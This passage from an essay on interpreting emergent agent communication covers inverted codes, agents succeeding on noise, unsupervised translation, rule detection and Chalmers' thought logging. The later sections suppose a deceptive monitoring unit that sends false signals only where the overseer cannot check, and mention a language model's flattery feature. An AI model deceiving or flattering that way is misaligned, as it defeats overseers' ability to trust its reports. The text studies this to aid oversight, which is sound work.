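Andreas and colleagues assumed that both agents follow the same policy, so a signal has the same translation whoever sends it. This assumption can fail when agents learn separately, as in Kondylidis and colleagues' experiments on successful misunderstandings.

In each of 1,000 runs, two agents played 10,000 rounds, each acting as both sender and receiver over the run. The sender saw a state, red or green, and the receiver opened or closed a switch. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the act was right and −1 if it was wrong. The sender never saw the act, the receiver never saw the state, and neither knew in advance which act was right for which state.

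By the end, the pairs earned the full reward. Kondylidis and colleagues count the sender's intent as met if the sender would have responded to its own signal as the receiver did. On average, the intent was met in only 49 percent of rounds. It was met nearly always in about 40 percent of runs and almost never in another 40 percent.

To see how a pair can succeed without it, suppose the right acts are to open the switch on red and close it on green. In an inverted run, agents A and B use signals x and y as follows:

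| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| A sends, B receives | A sends x, B opens | A sends y, B closes |
| B sends, A receives | B sends y, A opens | B sends x, A closes |

Every round succeeds. But if A received the x that it sends for red, it would close the switch.

Inverted runs are common because each agent tracks a signal's past success separately for sending and receiving, and nothing in the game connects the two records. If each direction settles independently on one of two possible codes, the codes will match about half the time.

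### A decoding table for each sender

Suppose an overseer records an inverted pair's signals and states but not who sent each signal. If red and green are equally common and each agent sends half the time, half of the x signals come from A, who sends x for red, and half come from B, who sends x for green.

| Record | Probability of red after x | Probability of red after y | Information about the state |
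|---|---|---|---|
| A's signals only | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| B's signals only | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Both combined | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

In the combined record, the signals appear to carry no information, although each sender's signals identify the state perfectly. Recording acts gives the same result, because B opens the switch on x and A closes it. The combined record does show that the act is right in every round. An overseer who finds perfect coordination and apparently meaningless signals has reason to suspect that the record omits a variable.

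The problem is harder to notice if one agent sends more often. If A sends three quarters of the signals, the combined record gives red a probability of 0.75 after x, and the signals seem to carry about 0.19 bits. The overseer might conclude that there is one code and the senders get it wrong a quarter of the time, even though neither has made a mistake.

The solution is to list each signal with its sender. The overseer can then read both agents, but can't answer an agent with that agent's own signals. To tell A that the state is red, the overseer has to send y, as B does. A simple test is to send an agent one of its own signals and see whether its act suits the state in which it normally sends that signal.

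Kondylidis and colleagues then added a third agent to each pair and let all three interact for another 10,000 rounds. The average reward recovered only to 0.80, which corresponds to the right act in 90 percent of rounds. Pairs with matching codes adapted to the newcomer, and the failures came from the inverted pairs. In those pairs, a newcomer that responds to x the same way whoever sends it can't be right with both A and B. One of the original agents could have changed its code, but by then both had stopped trying random alternatives. More exploration might therefore have repaired some of the inverted pairs.

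Three agents (A, B and C) that all interacted from the start nearly always developed a shared code, with an alignment of 98 percent. When A sends, B and C both have to respond correctly, so they need the same receiving rule. The same is true of A and C when B sends. All three therefore share one receiving rule, and each agent's sending rule has to fit it. When a fourth agent joined these groups, the average reward was 0.82 over the first 100 rounds and eventually returned to 0.99.

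Having three agents isn't enough if some of them never interact. When two of the three could interact only with the third, the average reward was 0.99, but senders would have taken the same action as their receivers only half of the time. After the experimenters let all three interact with each other, the average reward was still only 0.71 at the end of the run. The reasoning also assumes that agents respond to a signal the same way whoever sends it. Agents that recognize their partners could learn a different code for each one, and the overseer would then need a table for every pair.

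### Is this a misunderstanding?

The word "misunderstanding" doesn't fit the inverted pairs well. B responds correctly to every signal from A, and A responds correctly to every signal from B. Each sender's signals, considered separately, have clear informational and functional content. The receivers also don't fail to recognize an intention in Grice's sense, because what Kondylidis and colleagues call the sender's intent is just the act that the sender would perform in the receiver's place, and the sender doesn't need any idea of what the receiver will do.

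The agents are more like a Swede and a Norwegian who each speak their own language and understand the other's. The Swede uses "rolig" to mean "funny" and the Norwegian uses it to mean "calm", but they understand each other as long as each remembers who is speaking.

One agent would misunderstand the other if it assumed that both use signals the same way. A closes the switch when it receives x, so it might infer that B does too. Since A earns a reward after sending x for red, it would then wrongly conclude that closing the switch is the right act for red. Kondylidis and colleagues are concerned about this kind of inference, but the agents in their experiments don't make it. An overseer easily could, for instance by learning how an agent responds to the signals it receives and using that rule to interpret the signals it sends.

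The agents have separate environments to represent partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines. No people took part in the experiments, but Kondylidis and colleagues suggest including them in future work.

### Agents that succeeded on random noise

Even a separate table for each sender can describe the wrong features of the state. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) gave early evidence of this in *How agents see things*, where they repeated an experiment in which agents seemed to be learning names for kinds of object. Both agents saw the same two photographs, which showed different kinds of object. The sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 signals, and the receiver then had to choose the target.

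Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents random noise instead of photographs. The receiver still chose correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another version, the sender and receiver had trained on different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have made it harder to rely on details of a particular image. These agents still scored 87 percent on noise.

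When the experimenters made the other noise pattern the target, the sender's most likely signal changed in more than 99 percent of cases. The signals therefore seem to compare two inputs, as "the brighter one" does, rather than name a kind of object. An overseer who wrote "beaver" in the table for one of these signals might have matched the record and still been wrong, an instance of Foster's problem.

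The agents' internal representations suggested the same thing. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent's network represented every pair of images. These similarities had a correlation of 0.98 between sender and receiver, but only 0.33 between each agent and the image-recognition network that supplied its input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations. The agents' representations had become very similar to each other while losing much of what would lead a person to group the images together.

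Other experiments suggest that such results depend on the game and on how the agents learn. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), small changes to a game hardly affected success but greatly changed what the messages were about. The agents used 1,068 messages to describe 3,000 objects in one version, but only eight messages, mainly to describe color, in another.

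*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021) found that agents trained without randomly altered versions of the images could still communicate about noise. They also scored higher on ordinary images than agents trained with them, because they relied on low-level details, which made their code harder to interpret. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), by contrast, all the tested agents with pre-trained vision performed at chance on noise. This suggests that they didn't rely only on low-level features, though it doesn't show that their signals correspond to human concepts.

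*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) points out that two agents can have similar representations either because both preserve the relations between images or because both lose them. Measuring how similar the agents' representations are to each other therefore can't show whether they preserve those relations.

### Translation without paired examples

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated learned codes without any record of people playing the game. Their sender described a photograph with six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver had to pick out that photograph from a set of ten. The translation system learned from a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, without being told which captions belonged with which messages.

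Levy and colleagues scored each translation against captions that people had written for the photograph. Average scores for the different games ranged from 6.08 to 9.21 on BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases that runs from 0 to 100. Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.071, so the translations reflect something in the learned codes. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, although it had fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

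A second measure used CLIP, a neural network that rates how well a text fits an image. The best average score for the translations was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages. The best score was therefore less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of real captions. Some translations also included invented details. One ended with "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse.

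Under these measures, a message means what a person would say about the sender's photograph. This definition is closest to a decoding table of states, except that human captions determine which features of the state count. The measures don't capture what the receiver does with the message, which matters most when all ten photographs show the same kind of object. If every photograph contains a giraffe, the word "giraffe" can't help the receiver choose, but a translation that mentions a giraffe still scores well. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents in this game communicate about features such as camera angle, background and object size.

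Levy and colleagues propose a better test for future work, in which the receiver gets a message that the system has translated into English and back. They used captions written by people, but they did all the scoring with automatic measures and report no tests with human readers.

### Finding rules automatically

An overseer may also want to know what the parts of a message contribute. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm for this. The algorithm groups messages by a property of the image, such as whether both shapes in it are filled, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then removes positions that have the same symbol in every group. Finally, it links each remaining pattern to the properties shared by all images whose messages contain it.

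In one code for pictures of two shapes, seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three could indicate whether the shapes were filled and sometimes which shapes they were. The algorithm found nothing in the messages about the shapes' arrangement, although this was one of the three properties that defined each picture. Without this finding, an overseer might assume that the messages describe every property of a picture.

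The method treats meaning as information about the sender's input. Because a pattern's properties must hold for every image with that pattern, the standard is close to Dretske's requirement of certainty. For the pictures of shapes, Vanderplaetse and colleagues make this standard easier to meet by discarding messages that make up less than 15 percent of a sender's messages about a given combination of shapes and arrangement. This simplifies the rules, but it may also remove the unusual signals that an overseer most needs to know about.

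The number of rules is a poor measure of understanding. The clearest rules came from the pictures of shapes, where receivers chose the right picture only 24 to 36 percent of the time. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, they were right 94 or 95 percent of the time, but the messages were harder to break into meaningful parts. One sender used a pattern of seven symbols only for skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may struggle with such codes. They didn't test whether receivers rely on the rules or whether people can use them.

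A low score for an automatic method doesn't prove that a code is impossible to understand. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, trained a classifier to identify a sender's situation from its signals in a navigation game. The classifier was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Zhang takes this to show that the code is opaque, but the agents' code may divide situations differently from the one Zhang designed for comparison. The result also needs checking, because Zhang reports 2.6 bits of entropy for a set of four signals, which can have at most 2 bits.

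### Language models as interpreters

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, suggest using a large language model to interpret codes that are too complex to analyze by hand. Researchers would give the model examples of the agents' behavior together with the states of their environment and ask it to describe the code in English. For even more complex codes, they could train a language model on the agents' messages and then align it with human language. Wu and Xiao call these ideas tentative, and they analyze their own agents with other methods.

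The proposal doesn't include a measure of success, so it isn't committed to one account of meaning. Examples that pair behavior with states would naturally lead to descriptions based on informational content. A language model may describe a code fluently and still be wrong, as with the mouse in the translated caption. Wu and Xiao haven't tried the method on their own agents, so they have no results on whether it would help people.

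Wu and Xiao use a more demanding standard for their own small game. They count a signal as being about the sender only if it carries much more information about the sender's state than about the other agent's, the sender uses it in the same way across contexts, and the agents do much worse without the communication channel. The last condition concerns use as well as information. The control unit with its own temperature sensor would fail it, because the machine would run equally well without M1 and M2. Researchers could test a language model's interpretation of a signal in a similar way, by asking it to predict what the agents will do when someone blocks or replaces the signal.

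## Which account an overseer's understanding should satisfy

An overseer may understand M1 well enough to order filters but not know whether a particular M1 was a mistake, or what the monitoring unit will send when the machine runs hotter than it ever has. The accounts of meaning differ on what an overseer must know to understand a signal. One way to choose between these accounts is to start from what the overseer wants to do with the signals.

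### Five uses for a signal

To find out what is wrong with the machine, the overseer needs the probability of each state given the signal, which is the signal's informational content in Godfrey-Smith's version. The overseer can calculate these probabilities from a record of how often each sender uses each signal in each state, and current figures for how common the states are. The entry "leak or blocked filter" omits the odds, which the overseer needs to combine M1 with other evidence. Suppose a gauge gives a certain reading three times as often with a blocked filter as with a leak. If M1 leaves even odds, this reading raises the probability of a blocked filter to 75 percent. If a blocked filter was already nine times as likely as a leak, the same reading raises its probability to about 96 percent.

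The column of acts is enough to predict the receiver's act as long as nobody interferes. But suppose the overseer wants to send M2 by hand to stop a leaking machine for repairs. The original control unit would shut the machine down, while the one with its own temperature sensor would go on patching. The overseer therefore needs to know how the receiver is disposed to use the signal, and the best way to find out is to try each signal in each state. If the control unit is still learning, the overseer also needs to know its payoffs. Where leaks have become rare, throttling on M1 would give it a higher payoff, so the entry "patch" may soon be out of date.

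An overseer needs a standard of correct use to tell false signals from true ones, and the functional and propositional accounts give different standards. Suppose the monitoring unit sends M1 in one of every hundred cases of overheating, and sends it 201 times in 300 typical rounds. On Skyrms and Barrett's propositional account, M1 means "leak or blocked filter", so one of these signals is false. Under the original payoffs, M1's functional content is "leak", which makes 101 of them false. An overseer looking for a faulty sensor should use Skyrms and Barrett's standard, because under the other a technician would investigate 100 signals that follow the code. Functional content is more useful to an engineer who wants to know when M1 gives the pair no higher payoff than they would get without signals. Both standards require evidence about the agents' interests, and a decoding table doesn't show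 which standard its entries follow.

To read a new combination of familiar symbols, an overseer has to know what each symbol contributes and what follows from the combination, as the inferential account requires. Tests with combinations the receiver has never seen can show whether it uses the individual symbols too. To read a familiar signal in new conditions, the overseer has to know which feature of the state makes the sender choose it. Finding this out requires experiments that separate features that always occurred together in training, such as a leak and a fault on the left side. The two-row table doesn't cover a third signal, or a machine that leaks and overheats at once.

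Finally, the overseer may want to judge what the sender was trying to do. Only Grice's account, or a weaker version that replaces intentions with objectives, addresses this directly. The overseer can test for this by changing what the receiver knows and seeing whether the sender adapts. The original monitoring unit wasn't trying to do anything.

| What the overseer wants | Account that sets the standard | Evidence needed | What the table for M1 and M2 omits |
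|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the state | Informational content | Sender's rule and current state frequencies | The odds between leak and blocked filter |
| Predict the receiver's act | Information about acts; use, if someone interferes | Signals sent by hand in each state | Whether the act depends on the signal |
| Tell false from true | Functional or propositional content | Payoffs, and where the agents' interests agree | The standard of correct use |
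| Read new signals or conditions | Inferential role for new combinations; use for new conditions | Unfamiliar combinations; features varied separately | Unlisted signals and the features that trigger M1 |
| Judge the sender's aim | Speaker meaning, or a version with objectives | Changes in what the receiver knows | Audience and purpose |

### Reading the sender as well as its signals

Behavioral tests give only indirect evidence of a sender's aims. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should also look for propositional attitudes in an AI system's internal workings. A propositional attitude, such as belief or desire, is a relation to a proposition, for example that the machine is leaking. Chalmers thinks researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because a system in which "kill" and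 "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. He thinks they also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project that he calls thought logging, which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Such a log could separate cases that look the same in a record of signals. Suppose a more complex monitoring unit, one that does have goals, sends M2 during a leak:

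| Entry in the log | Mistake | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The machine is overheating | The machine is leaking |
| Goal | The control unit does what is best for the machine | The control unit shuts the machine down |
| Action | Send M2 | Send M2 |

The state, the signal and the receiver's act are the same in both cases. Chalmers also suggests logging a system's reasons by linking each attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. In the deceptive case, such a log might link the choice of M2 to a prediction that the control unit would shut down.

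A log could also contain information about the machine that the signal leaves out. The monitoring unit detects either a leak or a blocked filter before it sends M1, which it uses for both. If its network represents the two faults differently, an overseer who reads the network could order a filter only when the machine needs one. The overseer would then know what the sender detected, but M1 would be no more specific. Training may also have erased the difference, since the unit sends the same signal for both faults.

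Thought logging still leaves the question of what fixes meaning, because someone has to say what the internal states represent. According to Chalmers, most theories of what they represent rely on information, use or both. A pattern of activity may represent a leak because leaks normally cause it, or because it leads to behavior that suits a leak. An overseer can read M1 in the same two ways. Chalmers reports that information-based theories seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use-based theories often leave several interpretations open.

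The existing methods divide in a similar way. Probing trains a classifier to detect a feature of the world from a network's activity, so it relies on information. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to identify which squares held black or white tiles. They then altered the activity so that the probe would classify a black tile as white, and the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much better evidence than the correlation alone. But training a probe requires knowing the truth about what it is meant to detect, and Chalmers finds no obvious way to extend the method to goals. Systems that reason in words may state their goals, but he warns that these statements often misrepresent the internal process and are probably incomplete. In early 2025, then, the methods were weakest at identifying what a sender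 is trying to do.

Chalmers allows for attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a target temperature, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. The original monitoring unit may represent the state of the machine, but unlike the thermostat, it has no goal that could be listed in the log.

### When the account doesn't fit the code

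The original monitoring unit has only two signals for three states, so M1 is vague. An overseer who assumes that the unit wants to keep the machine safe may suspect that it is hiding something when M1 arrives and the filter turns out to be blocked. If a loose wire then causes the unit to send M1 during overheating, the overseer may look for a motive and change the rewards instead of replacing the wire.

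The assumption is more dangerous when it leads to trust. A person who wanted to protect the machine would raise the alarm about a fire even if nobody had told them which signal to use. The monitoring unit has a rule for only three faults, so it may respond to a fire with M1, and the control unit would then start patching. An overseer who assumed the unit cared about the machine would have less reason to test its response to a fire beforehand.

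Similar mistakes are possible when interpreting the inside of a network. Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers found in a language model, which is active when the model flatters its user. The feature may correspond to a trait of the model's behavior rather than to a thought about flattery or a goal of flattering, because a system can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery.

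The opposite error is to treat an adaptive sender as if it followed a fixed rule. Suppose a deceptive monitoring unit sends M2 only during leaks that an independent detector misses. An overseer who checks the unit against the detector will find no false M2 in the recorded leaks, and will probably conclude that M2 is reliable. A longer record of the same kind won't help, because the sender chooses to mislead only in rounds the overseer can't check.

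An account can also fit a code at first and stop fitting later. Suppose an overseer has translated M1 as "leak" and sees only that word on a screen. If engineers retrain the monitoring unit and it begins to send M1 for worn pumps, the screen will still show "leak". The overseer can easily miss the change, because they already know what a leak is and have no reason to ask what M1 means.

### One standard for each task, or the highest for all

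The comparison of tasks supports the view that the standard depends on what the overseer is doing. The best argument for this view is that knowledge sufficient for one task can be useless for another. Someone can know that a sender wants the control unit to patch without knowing how likely a blocked filter is, and vice versa. Chalmers defends a similar pluralism about explanation, because a description of a system's algorithm may best predict its actions while a description of its goals gives its reasons.

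The main objection is that overseers don't always know which task they face. A person who orders filters has no reason to check M2 for deception. If operators start to reward every shutdown, the machine will stop for no good reason, yet that person will still understand M2 well enough to order filters. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks need doing, and that person needs to know more about the agents than any single task requires, even if ordering filters doesn't require a theory of deception.

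A cautious overseer might apply the most demanding account every time, which means checking whether the sender has intentions. If it has none, the overseer has only lost some time, but an overseer who never checks may miss a sender that is working against them. The second error is much worse, so it seems reasonable to demand more understanding than a given signal may require.

Satisfying a more demanding account doesn't guarantee satisfying the less demanding ones. Grice's account is probably the most demanding, but an overseer could satisfy it without knowing the odds after M1 or how the receiver would respond to an unfamiliar combination. Taken literally, it would also make the original code impossible to understand, because there is no speaker meaning to find, even though two short rules describe everything the agents do.

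A more plausible version would require the overseer to check which accounts apply and then satisfy all the ones that do. An engineer could perhaps do this in a day for a game with two signals and three states. But for a network with about a trillion possible messages, every test for intentions takes time from other work, such as searching for rare mistakes. The demanding standard is therefore most reasonable where the sender can model its receiver and could gain from misleading it.

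### Prediction and control without meaning

Another possible answer is that an overseer needs only to predict and control the agents, and that nothing further is worth calling meaning. Cappelen and Dever write a dialogue with Alfred, an imaginary skeptic who similarly dismisses philosophers' questions about what AI systems mean. They also reply to the view that a system's outputs have no content and are merely evidence. On that view, M1 would be like a spot that indicates measles.

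The leak-and-filter code is the strongest case for this view. Suppose an overseer knows both agents' rules, the payoffs, how common each state is and what would happen if someone sent either signal by hand. Adding that M1 means "leak", or "leak or blocked filter", wouldn't change any of the overseer's predictions. The accounts then seem to disagree about which summary of M1 to write down.

Chalmers accepts that a purely algorithmic explanation will often predict an AI system's behavior better than one that mentions its attitudes. He objects that such an explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, may miss generalizations, and doesn't explain why the system acted. The first two objections matter more as codes grow. Nobody can list a trillion messages, so an overseer has to rely on generalizations such as "the third symbol indicates the color", which is a claim about what a symbol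 means. A skeptic can treat that claim as a convenient summary of predictions, but would then agree with the defender of informational content about nearly everything.

Control raises a different problem because it requires a target. An overseer can predict that rewarding shutdowns will lead the unit to send M2 during leaks, and can prevent this by changing the reward. Whether to do so depends on what M2 is supposed to indicate. Alfred could answer that this depends on what the operators want, which seems a good answer for a private code between two machines. It is less convincing when other people rely on the outputs. If a credit score is only evidence, it can mislead a bank, but an applicant who calls the score false has misunderstood what it is. Cappelen and Dever point out that when we give AI systems power over such decisions, we presuppose that they can track features we care about,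 such as creditworthiness. They think that sharing our concepts would partly justify our reliance on these systems. The skeptic will say that a good record of predictions would justify it just as well. But a record establishes reliability only for the conditions in which it was collected, and we need some idea of what the system is tracking to judge whether new conditions are similar.

### History and surroundings

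Many philosophers think that no inspection of the agents could settle what their signals mean. These philosophers, called externalists, hold that the content of words and thoughts depends partly on a person's surroundings. The best-known argument, which Chalmers summarizes, is Hilary Putnam's. He imagines a Twin Earth where a liquid with a different chemical composition, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. My word "water" refers to H2O, but my twin there uses it to refer to XYZ, even though nothing relevant differs inside our heads.

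Suppose, in a similar case for M1, that two factories train monitoring units with a third signal available, and the two networks end up with identical weights. Each sends M1 when the oil pressure falls. In the first factory, the pressure fell only because of leaks, and the control unit learned to patch them. In the second, it fell only because of worn pumps, and the control unit learned to switch to a spare. An engineer examining the two monitoring units would find the same low-pressure detector in both, but it is natural to say that M1 means "leak" in one factory and "worn pump" in the other. Informational and functional content both give this result, because they depend on which states occur and what the acts achieve. Externalism is therefore more a feature these accounts share than a rival to them.

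Cappelen and Dever build their theory of AI content on externalism. Because externalists look outside a speaker's head for much of what gives words their meaning, a system might produce meaningful outputs even if it is not much like a human speaker inside. But they think existing theories of meaning have been "excessively anthropocentric". For example, a theory may say that I refer to Aristotle by name because a chain of speakers connects my use of the name to him, and each of them intended to use it as the previous one did. A neural network may have the causal connection without the intention. Cappelen and Dever remove what is peculiar to humans from such theories and keep the more general structure. They choose between the resulting theories by considering what an interpreter would come to know. In the first factory, an overseer who reads M1 as "leak" will come to know about leaks, while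 one who reads it as "worn pump" will acquire false beliefs, which favors a theory that gives the first reading.

One question is how much we can remove from a theory before it no longer explains meaning. If intentions aren't necessary, something else has to distinguish M1 from rust, and for learned codes that could be training. Another question is whether the theory's starting point fits M1. In a review of the book for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Nikhil Mahant says its essential premise is the observation that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. A chatbot's sentences do seem to, but M1 corresponds to no human utterance and doesn't seem to mean anything until someone has studied the code. Cappelen and Dever's theory may still apply to M1, but we lack that first reason for crediting it with content.

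Chalmers gives the most useful reply for an overseer who can't investigate a system's surroundings. He thinks mental states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, and that this may be enough for many purposes of interpretation. An interpreter can use facts about the environment when they are available, and otherwise can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" without much loss. For M1, the description would be "whatever lowers the oil pressure around here", which an overseer could establish for a secondhand monitoring unit that came without any record of its training.

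Suppose the second factory buys both units from the first and installs them together. The narrow description correctly predicts that the monitoring unit will send M1 when a pump is worn, but it doesn't explain why the control unit then starts to patch a machine that has no leak. To explain that, the overseer has to know that M1 meant "leak" in the factory where the two units learned to use it.
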